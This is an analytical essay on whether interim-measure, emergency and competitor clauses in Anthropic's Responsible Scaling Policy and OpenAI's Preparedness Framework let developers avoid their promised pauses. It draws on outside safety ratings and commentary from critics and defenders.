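# Whether interim-measure and emergency-exception clauses make AI developers' pause commitments optional

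## Pause commitments and the clauses that qualify them

A pause commitment is an AI developer's published promise to stop training, deploying or storing a model until stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic published one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI has a comparable one in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies made these promises voluntarily.

Both also reserved ways to go ahead when the promised safeguards are not ready. An escape clause is any provision that lets a developer do this while still claiming to follow its policy. Outside raters and commentators object that such clauses turn the promise into an option, which the developer has a right but no duty to exercise. On this view, a pause is optional if the developer can easily avoid it whatever the state of its safeguards. Defenders answer that a stop rule with no exceptions would be neither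 credible nor safe. Much of the disagreement is about wording, because the clauses differ in what triggers them, who decides, and how good the substitute protections have to be.

### How an if-then safety framework works

The general design of pause commitments comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR was then called ARC Evals. Under its proposal, a developer states in advance which abilities it could not safely handle with its present protections and tests its models for early signs of them. If the signs appear before better protections are ready, the developer stops making its models more capable. METR also asked for an accountability component, so that outsiders could check whether a developer was keeping to its plan and notice if the plan changed.

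METR illustrated the rule with biological weapons. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help. It would also need to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's controls. Without the protection against misuse, the developer could not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If its security against theft was inadequate, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

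Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turns this into a procedure. It starts from a capability threshold, a level of model ability specified in advance that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

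Anthropic runs its full evaluation when a model is notably more capable than the last one that was fully tested. It defines this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with the gains from better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. The testers use versions without safety training, because that training could hide what the model is able to do. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. Anthropic expected that, for a substantial period, this might happen with models that nobody had shown to be close to the threshold.

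Once a model has crossed a threshold, or is treated as having crossed it, the developer must apply the security and deployment safeguards it promised for that threshold. For CBRN-3, these are the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard and Security Standard. The Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to show that the model withstands persistent attempts at misuse, partly through red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers. The Security Standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and similar groups. It does not have to protect them from states that specifically target the company.

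Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member whose job is to make the policy work, decide whether the safeguards suffice. Before the company moves forward, they share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees outside management who have a role in the company's governance. If the two cannot show that the safeguards suffice, Anthropic restricts deployment and further training.

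The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has much the same structure. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two capability levels in each, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs security controls during development and, before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

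### Section 6.2 of Anthropic's 2025 policy

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 covers cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately. The company commits to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards are ready.

The first covers interim measures, which are substitute protections that a developer uses until the required safeguards are ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve quicker or simpler substitutes if these provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard. For a deployed model, Anthropic's examples are blocking some responses, switching users to a less capable model in a particular domain, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, its example is storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that meets the ASL-3 standard. The two officers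 then share their plan with the board and the LTBT, but neither body has to approve it.

Taken literally, "the same level of assurance" means the company can change the method but must keep the level of protection. On that reading, it is not obvious what purpose the clause serves. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 requirements to be, in its words, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so the standard consists mostly of results to demonstrate. A quick measure that gave equal assurance would come close to meeting that standard outright. It could still lack the full threat model, the audit plans, and the documented case for each criterion. Either interim measures are a way to postpone that work, or "the same level" means something looser in practice. The wording is compatible with both readings, and the two people who approve the use of an interim measure also judge whether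 it is good enough.

Footnote 12 adds that, among options that satisfy the safety criteria, Anthropic will pick "whichever interim safeguards minimize changes to customer experience". Customer experience counts only after a measure has passed the safety test, so the footnote does not permit Anthropic to trade safety for convenience. But when several measures pass, Anthropic has committed itself to the least disruptive one, even if another would leave a wider margin for error.

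The second bullet, on stronger restrictions, applies if interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk. Anthropic would then replace the model with one below the threshold until the stronger model met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the model lacks the required security, Anthropic "will delete model weights", a severe penalty because retraining a frontier model takes a lot of time and money. Anthropic called the situation unlikely and added that, given the interim protections available, stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

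Only the third bullet contains a pause in the ordinary sense. While one model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic has not met it, the company will not train others of comparable or greater capability. It monitors each new model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and compares it with the existing one. If the new model is equally or more capable, Anthropic stops training until it has implemented the standard and established that it is sufficient for that model. Footnote 13 defines "comparable or greater" as at least the same effective compute. It also allows training to continue once the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place, even if the deployment safeguards are still missing.

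The bullet on training does not mention interim measures. On a strict reading, a substitute for the security standard lets Anthropic keep a model it already has but not train a stronger one. A looser reading is also possible. Anthropic's own example of an interim security measure is a small network that meets the full standard, and a company might argue that a training run inside such a network complies. Under the policy, that argument would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls on interpretation.

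Section 6.2 sets no deadline for interim measures, which last "until the ASL-3 Required Safeguards are in place". Anthropic required yearly re-approval for the full safeguards but not for the interim ones. The notification rules also differ slightly. The two officers inform the board and the LTBT before an ordinary decision to proceed takes effect, but for interim measures Anthropic promised only that the officers "will share their plan", without saying when. The general transparency rules in section 7.2 still apply. Anthropic publishes summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and it notifies a US government body if a model requires more than the basic ASL-2 protections. Neither rule explicitly covers the use of interim measures.

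### The emergency exception of 2023

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, has a broader pause commitment. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for the warning to appear about sixfold below the dangerous level, so a model that barely passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

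If a test triggered and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it showed that the test had been too conservative and updated the policy with a new one. Otherwise it would have to wait until it had defined the next safety level and implemented that level's security measures. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down the weights and convene its senior officers to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.2 has no equivalent promise, but in it Anthropic undertakes to run exercises and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

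The 2023 text has no general interim-measures clause. The closest provision covers models already on the market that turn out to be more dangerous than testing had indicated. Anthropic would stop deploying them to new customers and, if it found a safety emergency, quickly add the minimum safeguards needed for "responsible continued service to existing customers".

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an emergency exception. In "a situation of extreme emergency", Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example is a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and the exception applies only if AI itself would help in the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities, and it would publicly present the compelling case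 for doing so "to the extent possible".

These conditions are demanding, since even a careless commercial rival does not meet them unless its conduct is about to cause a global catastrophe. But Anthropic set no limit on how far the loosening could go or how long it could last, and "could envisage" reads more like a forecast than a rule.

Anthropic put the emergency exception in its Update Process, the procedure for changing the policy, which required board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Using the exception would therefore fall somewhere between amending the policy, which changes its text, and invoking an escape clause in a particular case, which leaves the text unchanged. Anthropic would be relaxing its rules, as in an amendment, but on grounds it had announced beforehand, as in an invocation.

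### When a competitor goes ahead

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, did not let the company justify a catastrophic risk on the grounds that a rival's model posed the same risk. The policy based a model's safety level on how much risk the model added to a baseline, and a footnote excluded other advanced AI systems from that baseline. The level could come down later if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as a source of that information, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

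By version 2.2, Anthropic had replaced the emergency exception with a competitor clause, an escape clause that applies when another developer proceeds without comparable safeguards. In footnote 17, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another actor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk for the world. The policy's changelog, which describes the most notable changes in each version, mentions neither the exception's removal nor the new clause.

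Anthropic's reason is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what other developers' systems already impose. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds little risk. The argument is weaker where the danger comes from a model's own behaviour inside the company that runs it, because a rival's carelessness does not make an accident at Anthropic any less likely. Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research are partly about this second kind of danger, but footnote 17 does not distinguish between thresholds.

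If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would admit how much danger AI as a whole was creating, its own models included, and would put substantial effort into persuading the US government to regulate. It did not say how far it could lower them. The footnote is attached to the sentence on policy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose these changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. This suggests that lowering the safeguards would follow the same process, in which case Anthropic would also have to publish the revised policy before the change took effect.

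OpenAI's competitor clause is section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, "Marginal risk". It applies if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

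OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's footnote in three ways. OpenAI has to wait until the event has happened, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was only "on track". OpenAI also has to assess the added risk case by case, which Anthropic asserted beforehand would be small. Finally, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If the rival has almost none, however, OpenAI can meet that requirement with very few, and the protection then depends entirely on its own judgement that overall risk has not meaningfully risen.

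Competitors' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary deployment decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it takes into account the baseline risk from non-OpenAI models that have crossed the same threshold. This is part of the normal procedure under section 4.2, so OpenAI does not have to meet the three conditions of section 4.3 or acknowledge an adjustment. OpenAI has no separate interim-measures clause and arguably has little need of one, because its lists of safeguards are illustrative and any safeguards the decision-makers accept as sufficiently minimising the risk meet the standard.

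A competitor's conduct can affect what Anthropic and OpenAI must do after a model crosses a threshold, but not whether the model has crossed it. Both companies use fixed baselines. Anthropic measures CBRN-3 against what an attacker could do with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021.

### METR's condition

This flexibility goes back to METR. On its 2023 page, METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, which could leave the world no safer or even worse off. To reduce this danger, it suggested that developers write an exception into their policies. A developer could continue scaling in some scenarios if it believed the risks from other actors' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy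 for regulation. Meanwhile, it would keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

METR's condition is that the developer should openly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the exception and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It should also make clear that AI systems, including its own, pose catastrophic risks now, and be accountable for the decision to proceed. METR does not list the general public among those to tell, although a statement to all employees of a large company would probably not stay private for long.

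Neither company adopted this condition in full. Anthropic's footnote 17 comes closest, since it includes acknowledging the overall risk and lobbying for regulation. But Anthropic would lobby while its safeguards were lowered, whereas METR wanted developers to exhaust lobbying before lowering them, and Anthropic did not commit to calling its own scaling unsafe. OpenAI may use its clause only after concluding that the adjustment adds no meaningful risk, so its public acknowledgement would come with a reassurance. METR wanted developers to admit danger in absolute terms, which a company can avoid by reasoning about marginal risk.

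### Which texts still apply

All three Anthropic provisions have lapsed. According to Anthropic's online version list (2026), version 2.0 replaced version 1.0 on 15 October 2024, and version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, still addresses competitors, in an appendix on commitments related to them. METR's text was a proposal and never bound anyone.

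It is unclear whether the April 2025 wording of OpenAI's clause still stands. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

The table compares the provisions as their authors wrote them.

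| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Standard to meet | Time limit | Who is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures (Anthropic, RSP v2.2, section 6.2) | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard | None; lasts until the safeguards are in place | Board and LTBT |
| Emergency exception (Anthropic, RSP v1.0) | A clearly bad actor scales recklessly, global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help the defence | Board, after consulting the LTBT; government authorities also consulted | A compelling case; no minimum safeguards | None | Government authorities; the public "to the extent possible" |
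| Competitor clause (Anthropic, RSP v2.2, footnote 17) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk for the world | No one named; the board, if the ordinary procedure for policy changes applies | No minimum safeguards | None | US government; the public, through the revised policy |
| Competitor clause (OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, section 4.3) | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards more protective than the rival's | None | The public |
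| Proposed flexibility clause (METR, 2023) | Unacceptable risk from others' scaling, after the developer has exhausted other avenues | The developer; no body named | No minimum safeguards; dangerous-capability testing continues | None | Employees, board and state authorities |

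## The argument that interim-measure clauses make pausing optional

Critics of Anthropic's interim-measures clause argue that even a company following the text in good faith would almost always find a permitted way to continue, so the promise to pause would bind only a company that already wanted to pause. Outside organisations that grade AI developers' safety frameworks have made parts of this case, although most of their criticism concerns discretion in general or clauses about competitors.

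### What the outside raters scored

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0% (the company does not mention the subject) to 100%. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, the version that contains section 6.2.

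One criterion is whether a developer has a policy of pausing development when it cannot achieve the controls it requires, until it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) scored highest, at 50%, the mark for a partial commitment with important gaps. The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for promising to pause the training of more capable models and for mentioning the withdrawal of a deployed model as a last resort, but mark it down for weaker language about deployment. As an example, they quote its promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which introduces the interim measures. They object to the vagueness of that sentence, so they criticize the measures themselves only by implication.

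The total scores are a poor measure of pausing because the halting criterion makes up only about 3% of the total under the published weights. It counts for 20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of one of four equal dimensions. A perfect halting policy would have raised Anthropic's score by less than two points.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven independent experts to grade nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. None of the index's 37 indicators deals only with pausing, which is covered under "Safety Frameworks", a group of four indicators that the institute adapted from SaferAI's work.

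The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These complaints are about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and clauses that depend on competitors. They apply to interim measures only by analogy. In both cases, the developer decides for itself that it can delay the safeguards it originally promised.

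The table shows the four highest halting scores from Stelling and colleagues alongside the grades the Future of Life Institute later gave the same companies for their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Halting score | Gap in the halting policy | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | Weaker language for deployment than for training | B- |
| OpenAI | 50% | Nothing on withdrawing a model already in use | C+ |
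| Meta | 50% | Covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat | C- |
| xAI | 50% | The company "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | D |

Companies with the same halting score received very different grades. The institute's reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the weakened pledges lowered any company's grade. Anthropic received the best grade in the group even though a reviewer accused it of damaging everyone else's frameworks.

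AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, before Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues quote its overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta; their own scores were 20% and 21%. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit written commitments, since other raters also count things like safety research.

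The SaferAI criticism comes closest to calling pauses optional in its findings on discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for pauses and leave the final decision to executives. They concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve internally than at helping outsiders hold them to account. They also allowed that flexibility may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards work, and that independent audits could provide accountability even without firm public promises. Their scores measure what a company has written down, and its practice may be better or worse.

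### From the wording to an option

These general complaints lead to a more specific argument about section 6.2. Suppose that, under version 2.2, Anthropic had a new model that it could not show to be below the CBRN-3 threshold, and its protections against misuse needed three more months of work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could either hold the model back for three months or approve interim measures and release it.

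Anthropic would first need a substitute that gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard. Its examples include blocking some responses and making automated monitoring more sensitive, but it did not specify how much to block or how sensitive the monitoring should be. The standard has no numerical threshold either. It requires Anthropic to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. A footnote leaves open how many hours and how much access the testers should have, and what counts as a pass.

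Anthropic's reason is that a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly the company can respond to jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). That is a fair engineering point, but without a pass mark the two officers would be declaring two things equal when nobody had measured either. The lack of a pass mark is common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored no developer above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

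The people making this judgement also have reasons to want a particular answer. With a three-month delay, the company would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, and the chief executive answers for both. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, and a conscientious officer could refuse. But the same officer also approves training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role was to make decisions or to challenge them. High-risk industries separate the two so that commercial pressure does not override safety. Anthropic scored 25% on having people whose role is to challenge management.

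The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive also decides how to read the policy where it is unintentionally ambiguous, and Anthropic aims to clarify the wording in the next update. A doubtful use of interim measures could therefore go ahead before the wording is clarified.

If the interim measures are approved, Section 6.2 sets no date by which the permanent safeguards must be ready, and this changes the company's incentives. During a pause, each week without safeguards costs money, so the company has a strong reason to finish them. Once the model is earning revenue under interim measures, much of that pressure disappears, and the remaining work consists partly of audit plans and documentation that customers never see. Some pressure would remain if the interim substitutes annoyed customers, for example by blocking legitimate biology questions, but footnote 12 weakens it by giving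 preference to the least disruptive substitute.

Outsiders might not know that any of this had happened. Anthropic promised to share an interim plan only with the board and the LTBT. It also promised to release information periodically about "implementation challenges", which could include a missing safeguard, but it would choose the timing and level of detail. The public may learn even less if a model is still in training or has only a limited release, because Anthropic expected to give its evaluation details to a US government body instead.

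Critics can also point to Anthropic's prediction that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Anthropic may have meant only that good substitutes would usually exist. But the prediction appears in the rule that the two officers apply, so an officer who wanted to withdraw a model would be arguing for an outcome that the rule describes as rare.

This last point is weaker than the others because "rarely" refers to withdrawing a model and deleting its weights. Anthropic did not make the same prediction about pausing training.

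### Why the gaps matter together

None of these gaps is unusual on its own. A safety rule can leave the choice of method open if an independent inspector judges the result. Executives with a commercial interest can apply a numerical test fairly reliably, because anyone with the data can repeat it. An open-ended permission is less worrying when the public can see it and ask every month why it is still in force.

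The gaps in Section 6.2 make each other worse. Its standard is vague, and the officers who apply it have a stake in the outcome. That stake would matter less if outsiders could review the decision, but Anthropic did not promise to publish it. A deadline would limit the damage from a poor decision made in private by forcing the officers to defend it again, but the section sets none.

The clause gives a board member who receives the plan no pass mark to compare with the test results, no expiry date and no vote on whether the plan goes ahead. The board member can still object, and a chief executive would be unwise to ignore a worried board. But that pressure would come from the board's general authority over the company, since the clause only requires the officers to inform the board.

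Together, these gaps make interim measures procedurally easy to use. For a pause to be optional in the sense used here, a company must also be able to avoid it easily, whatever the state of its safeguards. If the officers approve only substitutes that are as good as the standard, the clause doesn't help a company with poor safeguards. The critics' case therefore depends on what happens when the officers approve a substitute that falls short.

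### Who would notice a weak substitute

Read literally, "the same level of assurance" is a demanding test. If Anthropic could not stop skilled users from getting weapons advice from a model, neither officer could honestly approve its release, no matter how expensive the delay.

Some uses of the clause are legitimate and should not be controversial. One of Anthropic's examples is switching users to a less capable model in a particular domain. If the company reliably sent every question about dangerous biology to a model well below the threshold, it might remove more risk than the permanent safeguards would. A pause would then add little safety and cause considerable disruption. The clause is more worrying where the substitute depends on judgement, as with more sensitive monitoring, because a small shortfall would be hard to see.

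Employees are the people most likely to see a breach of the policy. Anthropic promised to let them report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer would have approved the interim measures, so a complaint about them would go to one of the people responsible. To address this, Anthropic undertook to set up a way to report the officer's own conduct to board members, and to protect people who did so from retaliation. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues gave these provisions 90%, one of Anthropic's best scores.

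But employees can report only what they know about. Anthropic promised to share summaries of its Safeguards Reports with its staff but did not promise to do the same for interim plans. The people who helped build the substitute would know about it, but a biologist elsewhere in the company who could spot its weakness might not.

Anthropic planned to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that both officers had approved the interim measures and sent their plan to the board and the LTBT, but would have no mandate to decide whether the measures were as good as the standard. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on independent verification that its safeguards were sufficient, giving it 25% for security and 10% for deployment.

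The test therefore depends on the two officers' willingness to apply it. The clause does little harm if they are honest and cautious, but if they are under pressure, a weak substitute could last until an employee complained, a board member pressed the issue or an outsider found a way past the safeguards.

### Whether an interim security measure lifts the training pause

The bullet on training is the main obstacle to the critics' argument. It pauses training of comparable or stronger models until Anthropic has "implemented" the ASL-3 Security Standard. The two officers could end the pause by approving an interim security measure only if that measure counts as implementing the standard. Otherwise, the pause would continue until the real security work was done.

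The doubt comes from Anthropic's own example, the isolated network, because a network "that meets the ASL-3 Standard" would seem to implement it.

The rest of the section suggests that approving an interim measure does not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic said it would use interim measures "until the ASL-3 Required Safeguards are in place". If approving an interim measure put those safeguards in place, the interim period would end as soon as it began, and there would be no reason to distinguish the measures from the safeguards. Anthropic also described the substitutes as "faster or simpler to implement" than the standard, which makes sense only if they differ from it.

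The standard would also require Anthropic to model likely threats, secure the chain of software and hardware used to build its models, and plan for independent audits and for experts to test its defences by attacking them. Anthropic expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. A single isolated network would provide the required access controls and perhaps some of the monitoring, but very little of the rest.

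Anthropic's example is also small in scale. It involves storing a model's weights, which a company can do on a few machines that few people use. Training a stronger model takes a very large number of connected chips and many engineers with access to them. Isolating that whole system to the ASL-3 level would probably require much of the work that the interim measure was supposed to postpone.

The bullet also requires that, before training resumes, Anthropic has "established it is sufficient for the model", meaning that the ASL-3 Security Standard protects the new model well enough. A more capable model might need stronger protection against theft than the existing one. A company that persuaded itself that its isolated network implemented the standard would still have to show that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

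On the better reading, interim measures do not lift the training pause. The pause would then be expensive for a leading developer, because its next major model is usually meant to be more capable than its last. Anthropic could keep training smaller models but could not continue its most important work. A company that accepted this reading would have no easy way to avoid the pause, so the pause would not be optional.

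Even so, the bullet has limits that support the critics' argument. It does not apply when only the deployment safeguards are missing. If the isolated-network example counts as unintentional ambiguity, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide which reading applied while an expensive training run was on hold.

Section 6.2 also applies only to models that need ASL-3 safeguards. For more dangerous models, such as one that could substantially help a state weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require an ASL-4 standard, which it had not yet written. It promised to "identify and describe" the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. This promise looks stricter because it has no interim-measures clause, but a company can fulfil it by writing a document. The harder commitment, to have the safeguards working before continuing,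 would depend on what that document said.

The critics are therefore largely right about deployment, where two officers with a stake in the decision could replace a pause with measures that nobody outside the company had promised to check. Their argument is weaker for training, where the officers would have to stretch the text to avoid stopping, and other people inside the company could see that they had done so.

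### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Outsiders tended to describe the old policy without this distinction. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund summarised it as a commitment to pause "the development and deployment process" if Anthropic could not implement the required mitigations before reaching the next capability level. That summary of version 2.2 is about right for training but too strong for deployment, where interim measures could replace a pause.

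Some Anthropic employees seem to have described the policy in even stronger terms. One critic, who had accused the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, recalled employees replying more than a dozen times that the RSP was the commitment that really counted. They said it bound them to a mast, and that the critic should hold the company accountable for it. The image is of Odysseus, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could not act on temptation. It suits the bullet on training reasonably well but fits the interim-measures clause badly, because the people the rule is supposed to restrain can approve the exception themselves.

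## The argument that a rigid stop rule is neither credible nor safe

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company should never have let people think it had irrevocably bound itself to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the RSP according to Williams and Freund, has made this case in the most detail, writing in a personal capacity. That version took effect in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic.

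He did not expect such policies to bring about a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to test practices that lawmakers could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. He thought these goals did not require an unbreakable promise, because a company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary would be embarrassed to go without it. In his earlier work on if-then commitments, the design behind these policies, he had also suggested that a company might stop complying if someone who had made no such promise was close to building more capable models.

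Some of the defenders' reasons apply only to very long pauses. Others would justify rewriting the rule but not removing it.

### Losing the lead to less careful developers

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic described a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

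This argument depends heavily on how long the pause would last. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. A company that stopped for years would probably fall behind, but a leading developer can survive a three-month delay like the one in the previous section's example.

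Anthropic has since accepted a delay of this kind. In late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six more weeks for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said that no particular danger had prompted the extra six weeks. Karnofsky objected to a binding commitment, not to every delay, so this does not refute him. But it is hard to argue that any lone pause would be self-defeating when the company has chosen one.

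The argument also assumes that a safety-minded company needs to be at the front to do any good. Amodei has described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), noted that Amodei also accepts that a company can do this from second place. If so, losing first place would not end Anthropic's influence, though the company would still need to be near the front because safety research on advanced models requires access to them.

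People also disagree about how others would react to a pause. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would stop if it could trust the other to stop too, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. No leading developer had tried a long pause, so both predictions were guesses. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe those circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause.

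### Promises a company would not keep

Even if a pause were good for the world, a company might not go through with it. Karnofsky believes that no frontier developer would stop for long because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, a policy that promises a stop gives the public false comfort and is likely to fail when people need it.

Williams and Freund largely accept this. They say Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small when it was not. They had thought a real pause was unlikely anyway.

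Critics mostly agree that the promise was weak, but they object to how Anthropic benefited from it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, which he thought better than breaking them quietly later. But he said Anthropic had still broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure and whose conversations with Anthropic staff closed the previous section. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted the company held accountable.

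According to Habryka, the employees told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hacking programmes and was ready to pause if it could not. Karnofsky later described that goal as out of reach. Mowshowitz also reproduced an exchange in which a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

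Even if Hubinger's explanation is right, Anthropic may have given the wrong impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded this in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted. He said the company's tone, much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He also said early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

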